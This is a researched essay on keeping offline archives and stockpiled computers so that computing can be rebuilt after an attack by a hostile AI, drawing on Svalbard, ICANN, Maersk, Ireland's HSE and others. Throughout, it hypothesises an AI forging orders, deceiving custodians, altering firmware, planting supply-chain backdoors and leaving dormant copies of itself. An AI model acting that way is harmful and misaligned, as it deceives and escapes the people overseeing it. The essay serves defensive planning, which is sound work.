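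Maniatis and colleagues simulated an attacker with unlimited computing power who had taken over some of 1,000 members. The corrupted members behaved well for up to 20 years while they got onto other members' contact lists, then began voting for a false copy. The researchers counted the damage as irrecoverable if more than half of all copies were bad. At the best setting, this never happened with up to 34% of members corrupted. From 35% up to 40%, the highest share tested, it happened in at most 12% of runs.

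In that setting, after every vote, each library's computer refreshed a tenth of its contact list with institutions its own librarians knew. When it refreshed only 4%, the limit fell to about 23%. The librarians' relationships outside the network made it considerably harder to capture.

The simulation assumed that members ran several independently written versions of the software, so that one flaw could not compromise them all. A hostile AI might find flaws in every version and start with control of far more than 34% of the members. It could then use the repair step to spread altered copies, since an outvoted computer automatically replaces its own copy. An AI could also set off false alarms until librarians ignored them, or flood the members with requests. In the simulation, about 60 machines were enough to stop the voting, although the members would notice after nine months.

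Custodians of a seed do not need the voting that LOCKSS uses. LOCKSS votes on copies because publishers did not supply hashes of their journals, whereas a custodian can compare a disc's hash with the one printed in an old newspaper. If the disc is bad, another site can send a new one, which the custodian checks before shelving it. Even a majority of compromised computers cannot overwrite the discs already on the shelf.

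### Where to keep the copies

Different institutions in different countries should hold the copies, so that no single government can seize them all and no single foundation's bankruptcy can leave them all abandoned. Baker and colleagues praise the British Library for ensuring that no single administrator could affect more than one copy of its digital collection.

The sites should be far enough apart that no single war or flood reaches them all, but people must still be able to get to them. If the world's computers shut down, aircraft might not fly and petrol pumps might not work, so each region needs a copy that people can reach by road or even on foot.

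Fire and water damage are more likely than any attack. An ordinary fire safe keeps its contents below about 177 °C, which is cool enough to save paper but hot enough to ruin tapes, so custodians need a safe made for magnetic media, which stays below about 66 °C inside. The shelves should be above flood level and away from water pipes, and the discs should be in sealed bags with a humidity indicator inside. Local firefighters should know the building and be allowed to inspect it, because firefighters were not free to inspect the South Korean data centre.

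### Svalbard

Svalbard already has two vaults of this kind, the Arctic World Archive and the Global Seed Vault, which stores duplicates from seed collections around the world. A 1920 treaty gives Norway sovereignty over the islands, forbids naval bases and fortifications there, and rules out their use for war. This gives governments less reason to attack, but the treaty does not bind a hostile AI, and no garrison defends the vaults. The treaty also gives citizens of all its member countries equal rights to enter and do business, so someone working for an attacker could legally settle nearby.

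Permafrost keeps the old mine below freezing without electricity, which should make film last longer. But *Characterization of the chemical, biological and radiological environment*, by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), found six times as much ammonia in the Arctic World Archive's vault as at measuring stations on the mainland. It warns that little is known about how such air affects the film and its packaging. Norner's figure of close to 1,000 years is for standard storage conditions rather than the conditions in this mine.

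The Seed Vault opened in 2008 in one of the fastest-warming places on Earth. Its builders expected the ground around the entrance tunnel to refreeze after the digging, but it did not. In October 2016, during unusually warm and wet weather, water ran into the tunnel and froze. The water never reached the seeds, and Norway later built a watertight entrance, but a design that relied on the cold had begun to fail within ten years.

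One depositor has also used the vault to replace seeds it could no longer reach. ICARDA, a research centre for farming in dry regions, kept a large seed collection near Aleppo in Syria and had sent duplicates to Svalbard. In 2015, after the war had cut its staff off from the collection, it asked for some of the duplicates back, which was the vault's first withdrawal. Scientists grew the seeds in Lebanon and Morocco, and from 2017 they sent fresh duplicates to Svalbard. The centre made further withdrawals in 2017 and 2019.

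This is the best precedent for a recovery seed, because people rebuilt a lost collection from a remote copy. But they had aircraft, working research stations in two other countries, and several years, and the depositor had survived. Only the institution that deposited seeds in the vault can withdraw them. That rule is sensible for plant seeds, but if the depositor of a recovery seed didn't survive, it could leave a perfect copy that nobody had the right to collect. The contract should therefore name several successors in different countries.

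Svalbard is therefore a good place for the last copy, but a poor one for the first copy that people will need.

### Keys, seals and screening

Most vaults should require two people to enter together, so that one dishonest person cannot act alone. This rule gets weaker as more people hold keys. If an attacker has a 5% chance of winning over any one keyholder, the chance of winning over at least two is 1.4% with four keyholders and 8.6% with ten. Baker and colleagues add that in a crisis two people are likely to share a mistaken idea and so approve the same mistake. They think it is more effective to give each administrator access to only one copy.

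A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has been inside, but it does not keep anyone out. A numbered plastic seal is weak because an intruder can order another with the same number. Glitter nail polish over the edge of a lid is better because nobody can reproduce the pattern of flakes. Custodians photograph the pattern and check it against the photograph at each visit. The photograph has to be a print kept somewhere else, because an AI could alter a digital one.

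Background checks rely on databases that an AI might be able to edit, so it is safer to appoint people the institution has known for years. This can still fail, since Jia Tan spent over two years earning the trust of the XZ project. Visitors and repair workers need an escort who knows whom to expect, so that unknown subcontractors can't get in as they did at the South Korean data centre.

### If the attacker can hire, deceive or threaten people

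While a human criminal might bribe one guard, an AI could approach every custodian in every country in the same week, with a different story for each. The AI would then be a shared cause of failure across the sites, and that risk would far outweigh the calculated chance of all three copies failing independently.

Deception is probably the easiest way for a hostile AI to reach an archive. Custodians might get a fake video call from their director, or a forged official order to move the discs to a safer place. Under the rules, nobody should be able to authorise an opening by phone, email or video, and nobody should have the authority to order the last copy at a site destroyed. A mechanical time lock, which banks have used since the nineteenth century, can also keep the door shut for a day or more after someone asks to open it, giving the custodians time to visit the person who supposedly gave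 the order.

The same lock makes threats against a custodian's family less effective, as long as the attacker knows in advance that the custodian can't open the vault alone or quickly.

If the AI can command machines, it might use any electronics in the building to unlock doors, switch off cameras or set off the sprinklers. A vault for a seed should have metal keys, no network connection, and no equipment that could damage the contents if misused. Thick walls would stop a small drone or a hijacked truck, but not an army.

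None of these methods lets the AI replace the archive unnoticed, because false discs would not match the published hash. The AI's best option is to destroy every copy, so custodians have to decide whether to hide some.

An AI cannot attack a vault it does not know about, but it may learn of the vault by reading the builders' emails and invoices. People can also lose a secret archive without any attack. Baker and colleagues describe a company that closed a research laboratory and sent its projects on tape to another laboratory. Few people knew about the tapes, and by the time researchers wanted them, nobody could tell what was on which tape.

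Many known copies seem a better main defence than a few secret ones. Three or four discs with the most important software cost little, and 100 libraries could each keep a set. Even if an AI had a 90% chance of destroying each set, the chance that at least one survived would be 99.997%, provided the attempts were independent. They would not be fully independent, but attacks on 100 libraries would be hard to hide, and the libraries attacked later would have some warning. One or two secret copies would still be worth keeping in case the AI reached all the others, as long as several people in different places knew where they were.

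## Stockpiling computers and spare parts

Clean discs are useless without a trustworthy computer to read them, because a computer that an AI had altered could corrupt whatever it read from them. The archive therefore needs its own computers, with enough equipment and spare parts to keep them running for years without a supplier.

### Why clean software is not enough

If an intruder has altered the firmware on a computer's main board, that firmware can change the operating system while loading it, even from an unaltered installation disc.

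In most computers this firmware follows a standard called UEFI. Some UEFI malware survives a fresh installation of the operating system, as Spring and Radesky explain in *A Call to Action*, an article for CISA. If it can also survive a new hard disk, they write, people basically have to throw the computer away.

Attackers already use malware that can survive reinstalling or updating a device's software. Boutin and Vachon (2018), in *Malware Buried Deep Down The SPI Flash*, analysed LoJax, which hackers known as Sednit hid in the firmware of their victims' computers. It stayed there when a victim reinstalled Windows or replaced the hard drive. In April 2026, CISA (2026) warned of FIRESTARTER, a backdoor in Cisco firewalls that can survive both restarts and firmware updates. It had infected at least one American federal agency, according to SecurityWeek.

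An expert can often clean a machine by writing good firmware directly to the chip, but this is slow. Mark Lechtik, an engineer at Mandiant, says in README's *Deep-rooted firmware cyberthreats put defenders in a bind* that dealing with infected firmware can cost as much as or more than replacing every machine on the network. After a worldwide attack, defenders would have nowhere to buy replacements.

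A computer that has never been online is much better for a stockpile than a used one that has been wiped. Wiping leaves the firmware in place, and an intruder could have altered it at any time while the computer was connected. To alter a computer that has stayed in its box, an intruder would have had to reach it at the factory, on the way to the buyer, or in the vault.

### The kit

| Equipment | Purpose |
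|---|---|
| Laptops and desktops of several makes, with at least two types of processor | To read the archive, compare results and build software |
| Blank hard disks, solid-state drives and write-once discs | To install systems and carry files between machines |
| Disc drives, tape drives and their connecting cards, and a film scanner if the archive uses film | To read each medium in the archive |
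| Simple network switches and cables | To connect the trusted machines to each other and nothing else |
| Firmware chip programmers, clips and blank chips | To read and rewrite firmware without relying on the computer that contains it |
| Screens, wired keyboards and a printer with no network connection | To operate the machines and make paper copies |
| Power supplies, adapters, a generator and solar panels | To work when the grid is down |
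| Multimeters, an oscilloscope and an adjustable power supply | To find faults and start old equipment gently |
| Soldering irons, screwdrivers, capacitors, fuses and coin batteries | To repair the machines |
| Printed manuals and a battery clock | To do all this without the internet, and to set the machines' clocks |

Simple equipment is usually best. A basic network switch with no settings has little firmware for an intruder to alter, while an expensive one may run a whole operating system.

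ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, already keeps computers much like these, though not for recovery. Its staff use them offline a few times a year to sign the keys that let other computers check internet names. *KSK Ceremony Laptop and OS Replacement* (Pavez, 2018) describes laptops that have no hard disk or wireless and start from a disc. ICANN put two at each of two sites in 2010, and they still worked in 2018, when it decided to replace them as a precaution. The 2010 system disc lacked the drivers for newer laptops, so staff had to make a new one. A recovery kit should therefore include a system disc for each model of computer, tested on that model.

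### Buying without telling anyone

If a national library orders 50 laptops online for its archive, the shop, the manufacturer and the courier all know where the laptops are going, and so does anyone who has broken into those companies' computers. An attacker could tamper with only those 50 out of millions, so nobody else would come across the change.

An expert interviewed by Krebs on Security (2018) describes how governments make a "blind buy", arranging the purchase so that an attacker can't tell which machines they will get. People who protect cryptocurrency secrets have done the same on a small scale. For a ceremony in 2016 to set up the currency Zcash, the programmer Peter Todd bought a new computer from a random shop and destroyed it a couple of days later, according to Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony*. *Powers of Tau Operational Writeup* describes how str4d prepared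 for a similar ceremony in 2017 by withdrawing cash, leaving a switched-off phone in the car and walking into a shop with no particular laptop in mind. After choosing a model, str4d asked the sales assistant to pick one at random from the stock.

Glacier Protocol's *Extend Glacier security*, a set of instructions for storing bitcoin, also advises buyers to avoid the shops nearest their home or office and never leave the equipment unattended. The library could send five people to ten shops in different cities over several weeks. Tape drives and film scanners are harder to buy this way because ordinary shops do not sell them. The library could ask an institution that regularly buys such equipment to order several more than it needs, and then pick some at random.

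Buying machines at random does not help if the attacker has altered every unit of a model. The CyberWire's *BADBOX puts malware into the hardware supply chain* describes off-brand phones and television boxes that already contained a backdoor when major retailers sold them. An attacker can also alter the design before production begins. River Loop Security (2018) considers this the stage that gives an attacker the most access, and notes that manufacturing is hard to check because companies often subcontract it.

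Krebs on Security's expert says that spies who implant something in every machine then have to sort through an enormous amount of data. This may deter human spies, but a hostile AI could sort the data more easily. It might not need any data if its aim were to leave a dormant copy of itself.

A backdoor installed at the factory will still be there after ten years in a vault. Custodians can reduce this risk only by choosing machines from different manufacturers and years. Unsold, boxed computers from 2019 would be especially valuable, for the same reason as software from that year.

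Older machines lack some protections. When attackers broke into Cisco firewalls, the company found altered start-up firmware only on models that predate Secure Boot, which checks the firmware's signature as the machine starts. As with software, custodians could use the older computers offline and the newer ones for anything that needs a network.

### Inspecting and sealing the machines

Most buyers accept a new computer without checking that it is what the manufacturer built, according to *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Diamond and colleagues, 2022). NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) recommends asking for a platform certificate, a signed file in which the manufacturer lists the machine's serial number and internal parts. When the machine arrives, a program checks the signature and compares the list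 with the parts inside. Buyers should run this test on an isolated network and send back any machine that fails.

The test could reveal a network card swapped during delivery, but not a change made at the factory, because the manufacturer supplies the list. The NSA wrote its guide for business computers, and a laptop from an ordinary shop may have no certificate. A mixed stock makes sense here too, with some machines bought anonymously and others with certificates.

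Custodians can also examine the firmware themselves:

1. Pick some machines of each model at random.
2. Disconnect the power and battery, clip a programmer onto the firmware chip and copy its contents. A computer with altered firmware might give a false copy if someone asked it for one.
3. Compare the copies with each other and with the manufacturer's published file. Serial numbers and saved settings will differ, so somebody has to separate these from the program itself.
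4. Keep the copies and their hashes with the archive's other records.

If 5 machines in a batch of 50 had altered firmware, a random sample of 5 would have a 42% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 20 would have a 93% chance. Some firmware is inside the processor or other chips that a programmer can't read, so even inspecting all 50 machines would leave some firmware unchecked.

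The other machines can stay in the manufacturer's packaging, inside sealed, numbered bags. A 2010 message to NANOG, a mailing list for network engineers, describes how ICANN's staff kept their laptops and signing devices in such bags inside a safe. Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2018), written for similar work, has staff log the bag or serial number of every item they take out. On machines that people have opened, glitter nail polish can cover the screws and hinges.

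Electronic alarms seem less suitable for long storage. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) explains that a signing device needs constant power to detect tampering while switched off, so its battery can become a single point of failure. ICANN chose a replacement without this feature, partly because it wanted a device that could be stored without power for long periods.

### How electronics age on a shelf

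#### Flash memory

A solid-state drive stores data as electric charge, which slowly leaks away. JEDEC, the industry body that sets standards for memory chips, requires a drive for ordinary computers to keep its data for one year without power at 30 °C. For server drives, the minimum is three months at 40 °C, according to VAST Data's *Risk of Data Retention on Solid State Devices Stored Without Power*.

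AnandTech's *The Truth About SSD Data Retention* explains that these figures apply to drives that have already reached their manufacturer's rated write limit, though people often misread them as applying to any unplugged drive. A nearly new drive should keep its data much longer, but the standard does not specify how long.

Temperature also affects how long a drive keeps its data. *How safe is your SSD-stored data?* (Bushell-Embling, 2015) reports that for some drives each extra 5 °C halves that time. By that rule, three months at 40 °C is equivalent to a year at 30 °C, so the two minimums are closer than they look. A worn-out drive that kept its data for one year at 30 °C would keep it for about four years at 20 °C.

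According to an Intel note on Solidigm's website, data on flash lasts indefinitely if it is rewritten often enough, which is impossible while a drive is sealed in a bag. Custodians should therefore store solid-state drives blank and install the software from discs when they need it. Even a blank drive may not start. IBM's *Potential for SSD data loss after extended shutdown* warns that a long period without power can make drives fail altogether, so the kit should also include ordinary hard disks.

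Firmware chips use a more durable kind of flash, which manufacturers commonly rate to hold data for 20 years. A laptop from 2012 would reach that age in 2032. People can rewrite a faded chip from the archived copy, but they need another working computer. This is a reason not to buy every machine in the same year.

#### Capacitors and batteries

Power supplies and some main boards contain electrolytic capacitors, small cans that smooth the flow of electricity. Each has a thin layer of oxide inside that deteriorates without voltage across it. After many years on a shelf, a capacitor may leak so much current at full voltage that it overheats or bursts. Technicians can often rebuild the layer by raising the voltage slowly over several hours with the kit's adjustable power supply. If the liquid inside has dried out, they have to replace the capacitor.

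Laptop batteries lose charge in storage until they can no longer be recharged safely, and damaged ones can catch fire. Custodians should choose laptops that run from a power adapter with the battery removed, and store the batteries elsewhere. A coin battery on the main board keeps the clock running. When it runs out, the computer will usually still start, but with the wrong date.

Some equipment has a non-replaceable battery. ICANN's signing devices, for example, have built-in batteries with an expected life of ten years from manufacture, according to an ICANN notice quoted in Cryptech's *batteries*. ICANN had two devices at each of its two sites in case one failed. But it had bought all four at the same time, as APNIC's *Destroying the Root DNSSEC Hardware Security Module* (2018) points out, so they all neared the end of their expected life together.

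#### Moisture and tin whiskers

Moisture corrodes metal contacts. It also soaks into the plastic around spare chips, where the heat of soldering can turn it to steam and crack them. Sealed bags with a drying agent keep moisture out for longer, and a humidity indicator in the bag shows whether the parts have stayed dry. Technicians can dry damp chips by baking them at a low temperature before soldering them.

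Tin whiskers are hair-thin crystals that grow out of tin-plated metal, even when the equipment is unpowered, and can cause a short circuit when they touch a neighbouring part. Adding a little lead to the tin largely prevents them, but since 2006 the European Union has banned lead from most new electronics, and many manufacturers have switched to pure tin. Computers made before 2006 are less prone to whiskers, but their capacitors are now more than 20 years old.

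### Testing the machines or leaving them sealed

Custodians who never test the machines may discover in an emergency that none of them start. Regular tests reveal faults while shops still sell replacements, and running a machine also helps preserve its capacitors. But every test breaks a seal and gives somebody a chance to tamper with the machine. The test disc could also contain malware that alters the firmware of every machine started from it.

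The best compromise is probably to buy a separate group of machines for testing, of the same models and from the same batches as the sealed ones. Each test machine should stay in its bag until its first test, because the condition of a laptop that is run every year is poor evidence of how another will work after ten years without power. Once opened, a machine should stay in the test group permanently.

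Suppose custodians open ten test machines after five years and all ten work. If the true failure rate over five years were above 26%, the chance of all ten working would be less than 5%. ICANN's four laptops are weaker evidence, partly because staff had been using them regularly. Even if only 70% of such laptops lasted eight years, there would be a 24% chance that all four still worked.

### How many machines to store

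Suppose a team needs 20 working computers to begin a rebuild, and each stored machine has a 70% chance of working after ten years. The 70% is a guess. If the team stored 29 machines, about 20 would work on average, but the chance of having at least 20 would be 64%. With 35 machines, the chance would be about 96%.

This assumes that each machine fails or survives independently of the others, which is unlikely if they are all the same model. From 2003 to 2005, Dell shipped about 11.8 million office computers that were at risk of failing because of faulty capacitors, according to court documents released in 2010. Anyone who had stored 35 of them might have lost nearly all to the same fault.

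Suppose each model also has a 10% chance of a design fault that disables every machine of that model. The table shows the team's chance of having at least 20 working computers.

| Stock | Chance of at least 20 working |
|---|---|
| 35 machines of one model, no shared fault possible | 96% |
| 35 machines of one model | 87% |
| 50 machines of one model | 90% |
| 35 machines, seven each of five models | 74% |
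| 50 machines, ten each of five models | 97% |

If all the machines are the same model, the chance of having 20 that work cannot exceed 90%, however many the team stores. Splitting the 35 machines among five models lowers the chance of having 20, because a fault in any one model removes seven machines and there are too few spares to replace them. But it also cuts the chance of losing every machine to design faults to one in 100,000. To make a total loss this unlikely and also improve the chance of having 20, the team has to store more machines as well as more models.

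The models also need different components and firmware. Two laptops with different brand names may have come from the same factory, with the same firmware and capacitors, and so may share the same faults. Similarly, a change that an AI hid in one supplier's firmware could affect every model that uses it.

### What other stockpiles show

#### Saudi Aramco

On 15 August 2012, malware called Shamoon attacked Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. CNNMoney's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015) gives the account of Chris Kubecka, a security adviser the company hired afterwards. The attack partly wiped or destroyed 35,000 computers within hours. Oil production continued, but employees went back to typewriters and fax machines, and the company temporarily stopped selling oil to domestic tanker trucks because it could not process payments.

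Aramco flew staff to factories in Southeast Asia, where they bought 50,000 hard drives straight from the production lines. Kubecka said the company paid extra to get ahead of other customers, which raised prices worldwide until January 2013. Aramco took five months to bring its system back online.

Aramco did not respond when CNNMoney asked it to confirm this. Al Defaiya's *Cyber Attack Damaged 30,000 Saudi Aramco Computers* (2012) reports that the company said its main internal network was working again by 27 August 2012, 12 days after the attack. Both accounts may be right, since a company can restore its main network long before it has repaired every office.

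Buying new drives worked for Aramco because it was rich and everyone else's computers and factories still ran. After a worldwide attack, thousands of organisations would want the same drives, and nobody could be sure that the factories had not been compromised. New drives also would not have removed any malware from the computers' firmware.

#### Discontinued chips and devices

Armed forces have long had to store electronics, because they may use an aircraft for 40 years while the chips in it go out of production after five or ten. Before production ends, the customer estimates how many chips it will need over the aircraft's remaining life and buys them all at once. If the estimate is too low, engineers may have to redesign the equipment around a different chip.

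In April 2023, ICANN learned that the manufacturer of its signing devices would stop making them. It had acquired enough extra units to continue for many years, but its staff decided it would be imprudent to depend on them longer than necessary because the manufacturer's support was also due to end. A recovery kit will almost certainly outlive its manufacturers' support, so its custodians have to store repair manuals with it and have people practise using them.

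#### Power-grid transformers

Power companies keep spares of the large transformers that change the voltage of electricity on the grid. These transformers are difficult to replace quickly. In 2023 the companies told the GAO, the American government's audit office, that supply problems were their most pressing obstacle to keeping enough spares. Transformer prices rose by roughly 40% between 2020 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026).

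American companies share some of their spares through pools such as the Spare Transformer Equipment Program. The Climate Leadership Council's *The Next Project Vault Should Protect America’s Power Grid* objects that these pools mostly serve large utilities and leave out cooperatives and publicly owned utilities. Utility Dive describes a proposal for a "virtual reserve", in which the government would give manufacturers more certainty about future demand. If the government bought any transformers, it would probably sell them during shortages.

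A shared pool of spares works well when a storm hits one or two members. If every member lost its equipment at once, the pool would run out almost immediately, and the largest members might get equipment first. Hospitals and small waterworks that would need trusted computers in the first week should therefore have a few of their own.

#### Computers held for a rebuild

It is unclear whether any government holds computers for a rebuild after an attack by a hostile AI, and a government that did might not announce it. Such a reserve would be far easier to start than one for power transformers. Sixty laptops, including ten for testing, would cost about $60,000 at a rough guess of $1,000 each. A university or a hospital group could afford that without waiting for its government.

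## Rebuilding from the archive and rehearsing it

A rebuild would start with sealed discs, boxed computers and printed instructions, at several sites whose custodians might be unable to phone one another. It should wait until people have contained the AI, because an AI that could still act freely would attack the new machines too. The work would then go roughly in this order:

1. Custodians decide to open one copy of the archive.
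2. Couriers bring its discs and computers to a room with no network, along with a second set of discs from a different custodian.
3. Two people hash both sets on different machines and compare the results with the printed top hash.
4. Technicians start the first trusted computers and install systems on them.
5. They prepare golden images and install these on more machines.
6. Programmers fix the most dangerous known flaws, still offline.
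7. Technicians connect the new machines to each other and to nothing else.
8. Staff bring in data from old computers, a little at a time.

The attacker could get back in at any of these steps, most likely because somebody took a shortcut.

### Deciding to open the archive

Custodians need evidence they can check in person. They might require two of three signs: the authorities have shut down power or networks across the region, an official they already know has come to the building, and custodians at another site, reached by road, have come to the same conclusion.

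Custodians could open the archive for a false alarm, or leave it shut while hospitals fail. If only a minister in the capital can give the order, a blocked road might keep it shut. Letting each site decide alone after a week without contact seems better. An AI could cut a site off for a week to trick its custodians into opening the archive. But the AI would gain little if they opened only one copy and the other sites kept theirs sealed until the first rebuild had run for several months.

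A convincing letter may be more dangerous than a forged disc, because it can persuade people to ignore a failed hash check. For example, a letter on the national cybersecurity agency's letterhead might warn of a backdoor in the archived compiler, enclose a "corrected" disc, and say that the correction is why the disc doesn't match the printed hash. The printed instructions should therefore state that no later message can change them. If the warning is genuine, programmers can look for the backdoor themselves.

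The computers need closer guarding than the discs during transport, because a hash check will reveal a swapped disc but can't verify a whole laptop. For the computers, couriers have to rely on the seals and the printed photographs of those seals.

### Starting the first trusted computers

If both machines compute the same wrong hash for a disc, the disc is bad and another site has to supply a new one. If the machines compute different hashes, one of them may be faulty or compromised, and the team should use neither until a test on a third machine shows which result is right.

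Keyboards, printers and memory sticks contain small computers, so a memory stick can act as a keyboard and send commands. The team should use only the kit's equipment and block any spare sockets, because someone whose mouse breaks will otherwise replace it with one from outside the kit.

A few dozen stored computers could run a control room or a hospital ward, but a larger rebuild would also have to use existing machines. A technician can write archived firmware directly onto the main board's chip, fit a blank disk and install a clean image. If this takes an hour, 100 technicians working eight-hour days would need 56 days for 45,000 PCs. Other chips in those machines would still hold firmware that nobody could replace. The cleaned machines should therefore be kept on separate networks for less critical work, and never be used to build software for anyone else.

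Firmware should come only from the archive. If a network card needs a newer version than the archive holds, the technician should leave the card out, even if somebody has that version on an old laptop.

Write-once discs are the safest way to spread the images. One disc can serve many machines without carrying malware between them, while a memory stick could pick up malware from one compromised machine and take it to the rest. If each disc installed ten machines a day, 450 discs could cover 45,000 PCs in ten days, so the work on firmware would take far longer than the installation.

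AI has uncovered so many flaws in old software that programmers could not fix them all before people needed the machines. They should start with programs that receive data from other computers, such as those for name lookup and file sharing. The archive holds fixes up to its last capture date. If a later fix is only a few lines long, a programmer can read it on paper and type it in. No image should fetch updates automatically, because anyone who controls the update server can control the machines that trust it.

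### Building a separate network

The first network should be a few machines in one room, joined by cable through one of the kit's simple switches, with their wireless cards removed. Each hospital or power station can then build its own. Links between sites can come later, and only where a service needs them, because each link gives an intruder at one site a way to reach another.

Staff need new accounts, created in person by someone who knows them. Restoring an old account list would bring back every account the attacker had stolen or added. Administrators should hand out new passwords on paper, since people tend to reuse their old ones.

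The easiest way to undo all this work is to plug a trusted machine into the old equipment. To prevent this mistake, technicians could paint the trusted machines a bright colour and use connectors that don't fit the old equipment.

Restored software should not simply go back on the internet, even if everyone believes that the AI is gone. A server installed from the 2023 copy has years of published flaws, and an ordinary criminal or a program that the AI left behind could find it by trying one address after another. Some of the server's cryptography may also have become breakable. It would be safer for people to use the old internet only to fetch data occasionally, under guard, while they extend the new networks until they no longer need the old one.

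### Admitting data from compromised computers

A hospital needs its patients' records, which may be on machines the AI controlled. Opening a file can be enough to let an attacker in. Office documents can contain small programs called macros, and an attacker can design a picture to exploit a flaw in the software that displays it.

For a list of patients, the work might go like this:

1. Staff export the list from the old computer as plain text, with one patient on each line, and write it to a blank disc.
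2. They put the disc into a reading machine that does nothing else. A short program, which somebody has read line by line, accepts only what belongs in each field, such as digits in a date of birth or one of eight blood groups. It rejects every other line.
3. A second machine repeats the check with a program by a different author, in case the disc has compromised the first.
4. Nurses compare some of the accepted records with paper files, or ask the patients.
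5. Technicians keep both machines away from the hospital's network, and use them only for this work.

Staff can print other documents from the old computer and scan the pages into the new system. They can convert an X-ray into a plain grid of brightness values, which removes anything hidden in the file's other parts. Programs, firmware and AI models should not be transferred, because conversion would break them.

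A record that cannot harm the computer can still be false. If an AI had changed 1% of the records, checking 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered record. If it had changed only ten records in a million, the chance would be 0.3%. Doctors should therefore test a patient's blood group before a transfusion, even if the records list it. Technicians should also be careful with old repair guides, since an AI could have added a command that opens a way into the network.

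### What real recoveries relied on

Nobody has followed this whole procedure, but several organisations have lost most of their computers at once and recovered.

#### Maersk

On 27 June 2017 the malware NotPetya reached Maersk, the Danish shipping company, through an automatic update to a Ukrainian tax program. It destroyed 49,000 laptops and about 3,500 of the company's 6,200 servers, according to Adam Banks, who ran Maersk's technology (Computer Weekly, *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*).

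Maersk's chairman later said that staff had installed 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. This seems inconsistent with other accounts if the ten days began with the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Maersk’s Adam Banks Reflects on NotPetya Response and Recovery* lists only 2,000 laptops built by the ninth day. The consultancy Deloitte checked the security of all the new server builds, just over 1,200 in ten days. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* says the whole rebuild took five weeks. The chairman may have been counting from the start of mass installation. Banks said in 2025 that the business took three months to come fully back online, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO*.

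The installation could not go far without Active Directory, the Microsoft system that records an organisation's user accounts and what each may do. It runs on servers called domain controllers. NotPetya ruined all of Maersk's except one, which a power cut had taken offline. The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history* puts this server in Ghana. BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* repeats the Ghana story, but cautions that it comes from journalists, not an official investigation. Banks and Andy Powell, Maersk's head of security, both put it in Lagos, Nigeria, which seems more likely. They differ on how it travelled. Banks said the company jet collected the disk, while Powell said the server flew first class, as reported in The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*.

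Restoring Active Directory still took nine days, and Banks thinks the surviving copy saved up to four weeks. The copy was good enough because NotPetya did most of its damage within an hour. A hostile AI could have added its own accounts months before attacking, and Maersk would then have rebuilt its network with those accounts in it.

Maersk also had help from companies whose computers still worked. When shops did not have enough memory sticks for the new Windows image, Maersk sent it to local offices over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte. Staff bought laptops in high-street shops. Banks counted 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM, although Deloitte mentions a Deloitte team of only about 130. After a worldwide attack, these companies would be trying to rebuild their own computers.

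Maersk had backups of some systems, but the index to them was on an infected server. Keeping the index on paper would have been an easy way to prevent this problem, and an archive's index should be kept that way.

#### Ireland's health service

PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021) describes the attack of 14 May 2021 on the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services. Criminals encrypted at least 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations. The HSE switched off all its systems to stop them, so hospitals went back to pen and paper.

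Six days later, the attackers published a key for decrypting the files. Even so, staff had decrypted only 47% of the servers after a month. By 21 September, more than four months after the attack, they had recovered all the servers and 1,075 of 1,087 applications. A hostile AI would have no reason to supply a key, and PwC thinks that without the key the HSE would very likely have lost data, because it copied its backups to offline tape only from time to time.

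*Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, explains that the HSE's helpers examined the tool the attackers had given them, extracted the key and used it in decryption software they developed themselves. This is the right way to treat anything from a compromised source. The attackers' program could have done anything, so it was safer to take only the key, a short piece of data that does nothing by itself.

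Reconnecting the machines went less well. During the crisis, the HSE and its security contractor had to write the rules that each system had to meet before rejoining the network. Staff reconnected at least one possibly compromised system before anyone had cleared it. After an attack by a hostile AI, one such machine could restart the incident.

Staff also lost time because they had no offline network diagrams, no full list of which systems to restore first and no agreed way to communicate without email. They had to work out which applications the service used, and sometimes what an application was for. The centre ordered hospitals to switch off their systems and wait. One hospital instead had a contractor check its systems, found them unaffected, and was providing critical radiotherapy again within a week. This supports letting local custodians act when the centre is overwhelmed.

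The attackers had taken control of 26 accounts with administrator rights over a whole section of the network, which shows why old account lists are dangerous. But giving new accounts in person to all of the HSE's more than 130,000 staff would take 50 clerks about 27 working days at five minutes per person, so the people running urgent services would have to come first.

#### The British Library

In October 2023 a criminal gang encrypted or destroyed much of the British Library's server equipment. The library's *Learning lessons from the cyber-attack* (2024) reports that secure copies of its digital collections survived, but the library had nothing to restore them on. It had bought new equipment before the attack, yet expected the basic rebuilding to last until mid-April 2024.

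The library could not restore several of its main programs in their old form, because the makers no longer supported some of them and others would not run on the new, more secure systems. According to *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026) by Databarracks, a company that sells backup services, the library was still restoring systems more than two years later. Part of the delay was deliberate, because the library decided to modernise its systems at the same time.

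The case suggests that a seed needs old computers known to run its old software, because adapting the software could take longer than restoring the data. The library also had help that a rebuild after a hostile AI would lack, since its email and payroll ran on other companies' computers and worked normally throughout.

#### Stryker

Attackers can destroy a network with an ordinary administration tool. On 11 March 2026, attackers remotely erased devices at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, through Microsoft Intune, which the company used to manage them. *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) puts the number of erased devices in the tens of thousands. Cybersecurity Dive mentions a malicious file, so the attackers may have used malware.

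By late March Stryker had restored its electronic ordering and most of its manufacturing, and on 9 April, 29 days after the attack, it told regulators that its factories were fully operational, according to MassDevice. Stryker could call on outside specialists, and its suppliers were still in business.

No single account on a rebuilt network should be able to erase or reinstall every machine. Technicians would then have to do some jobs in person at each computer, which is slow, but an intruder could not do those jobs remotely.

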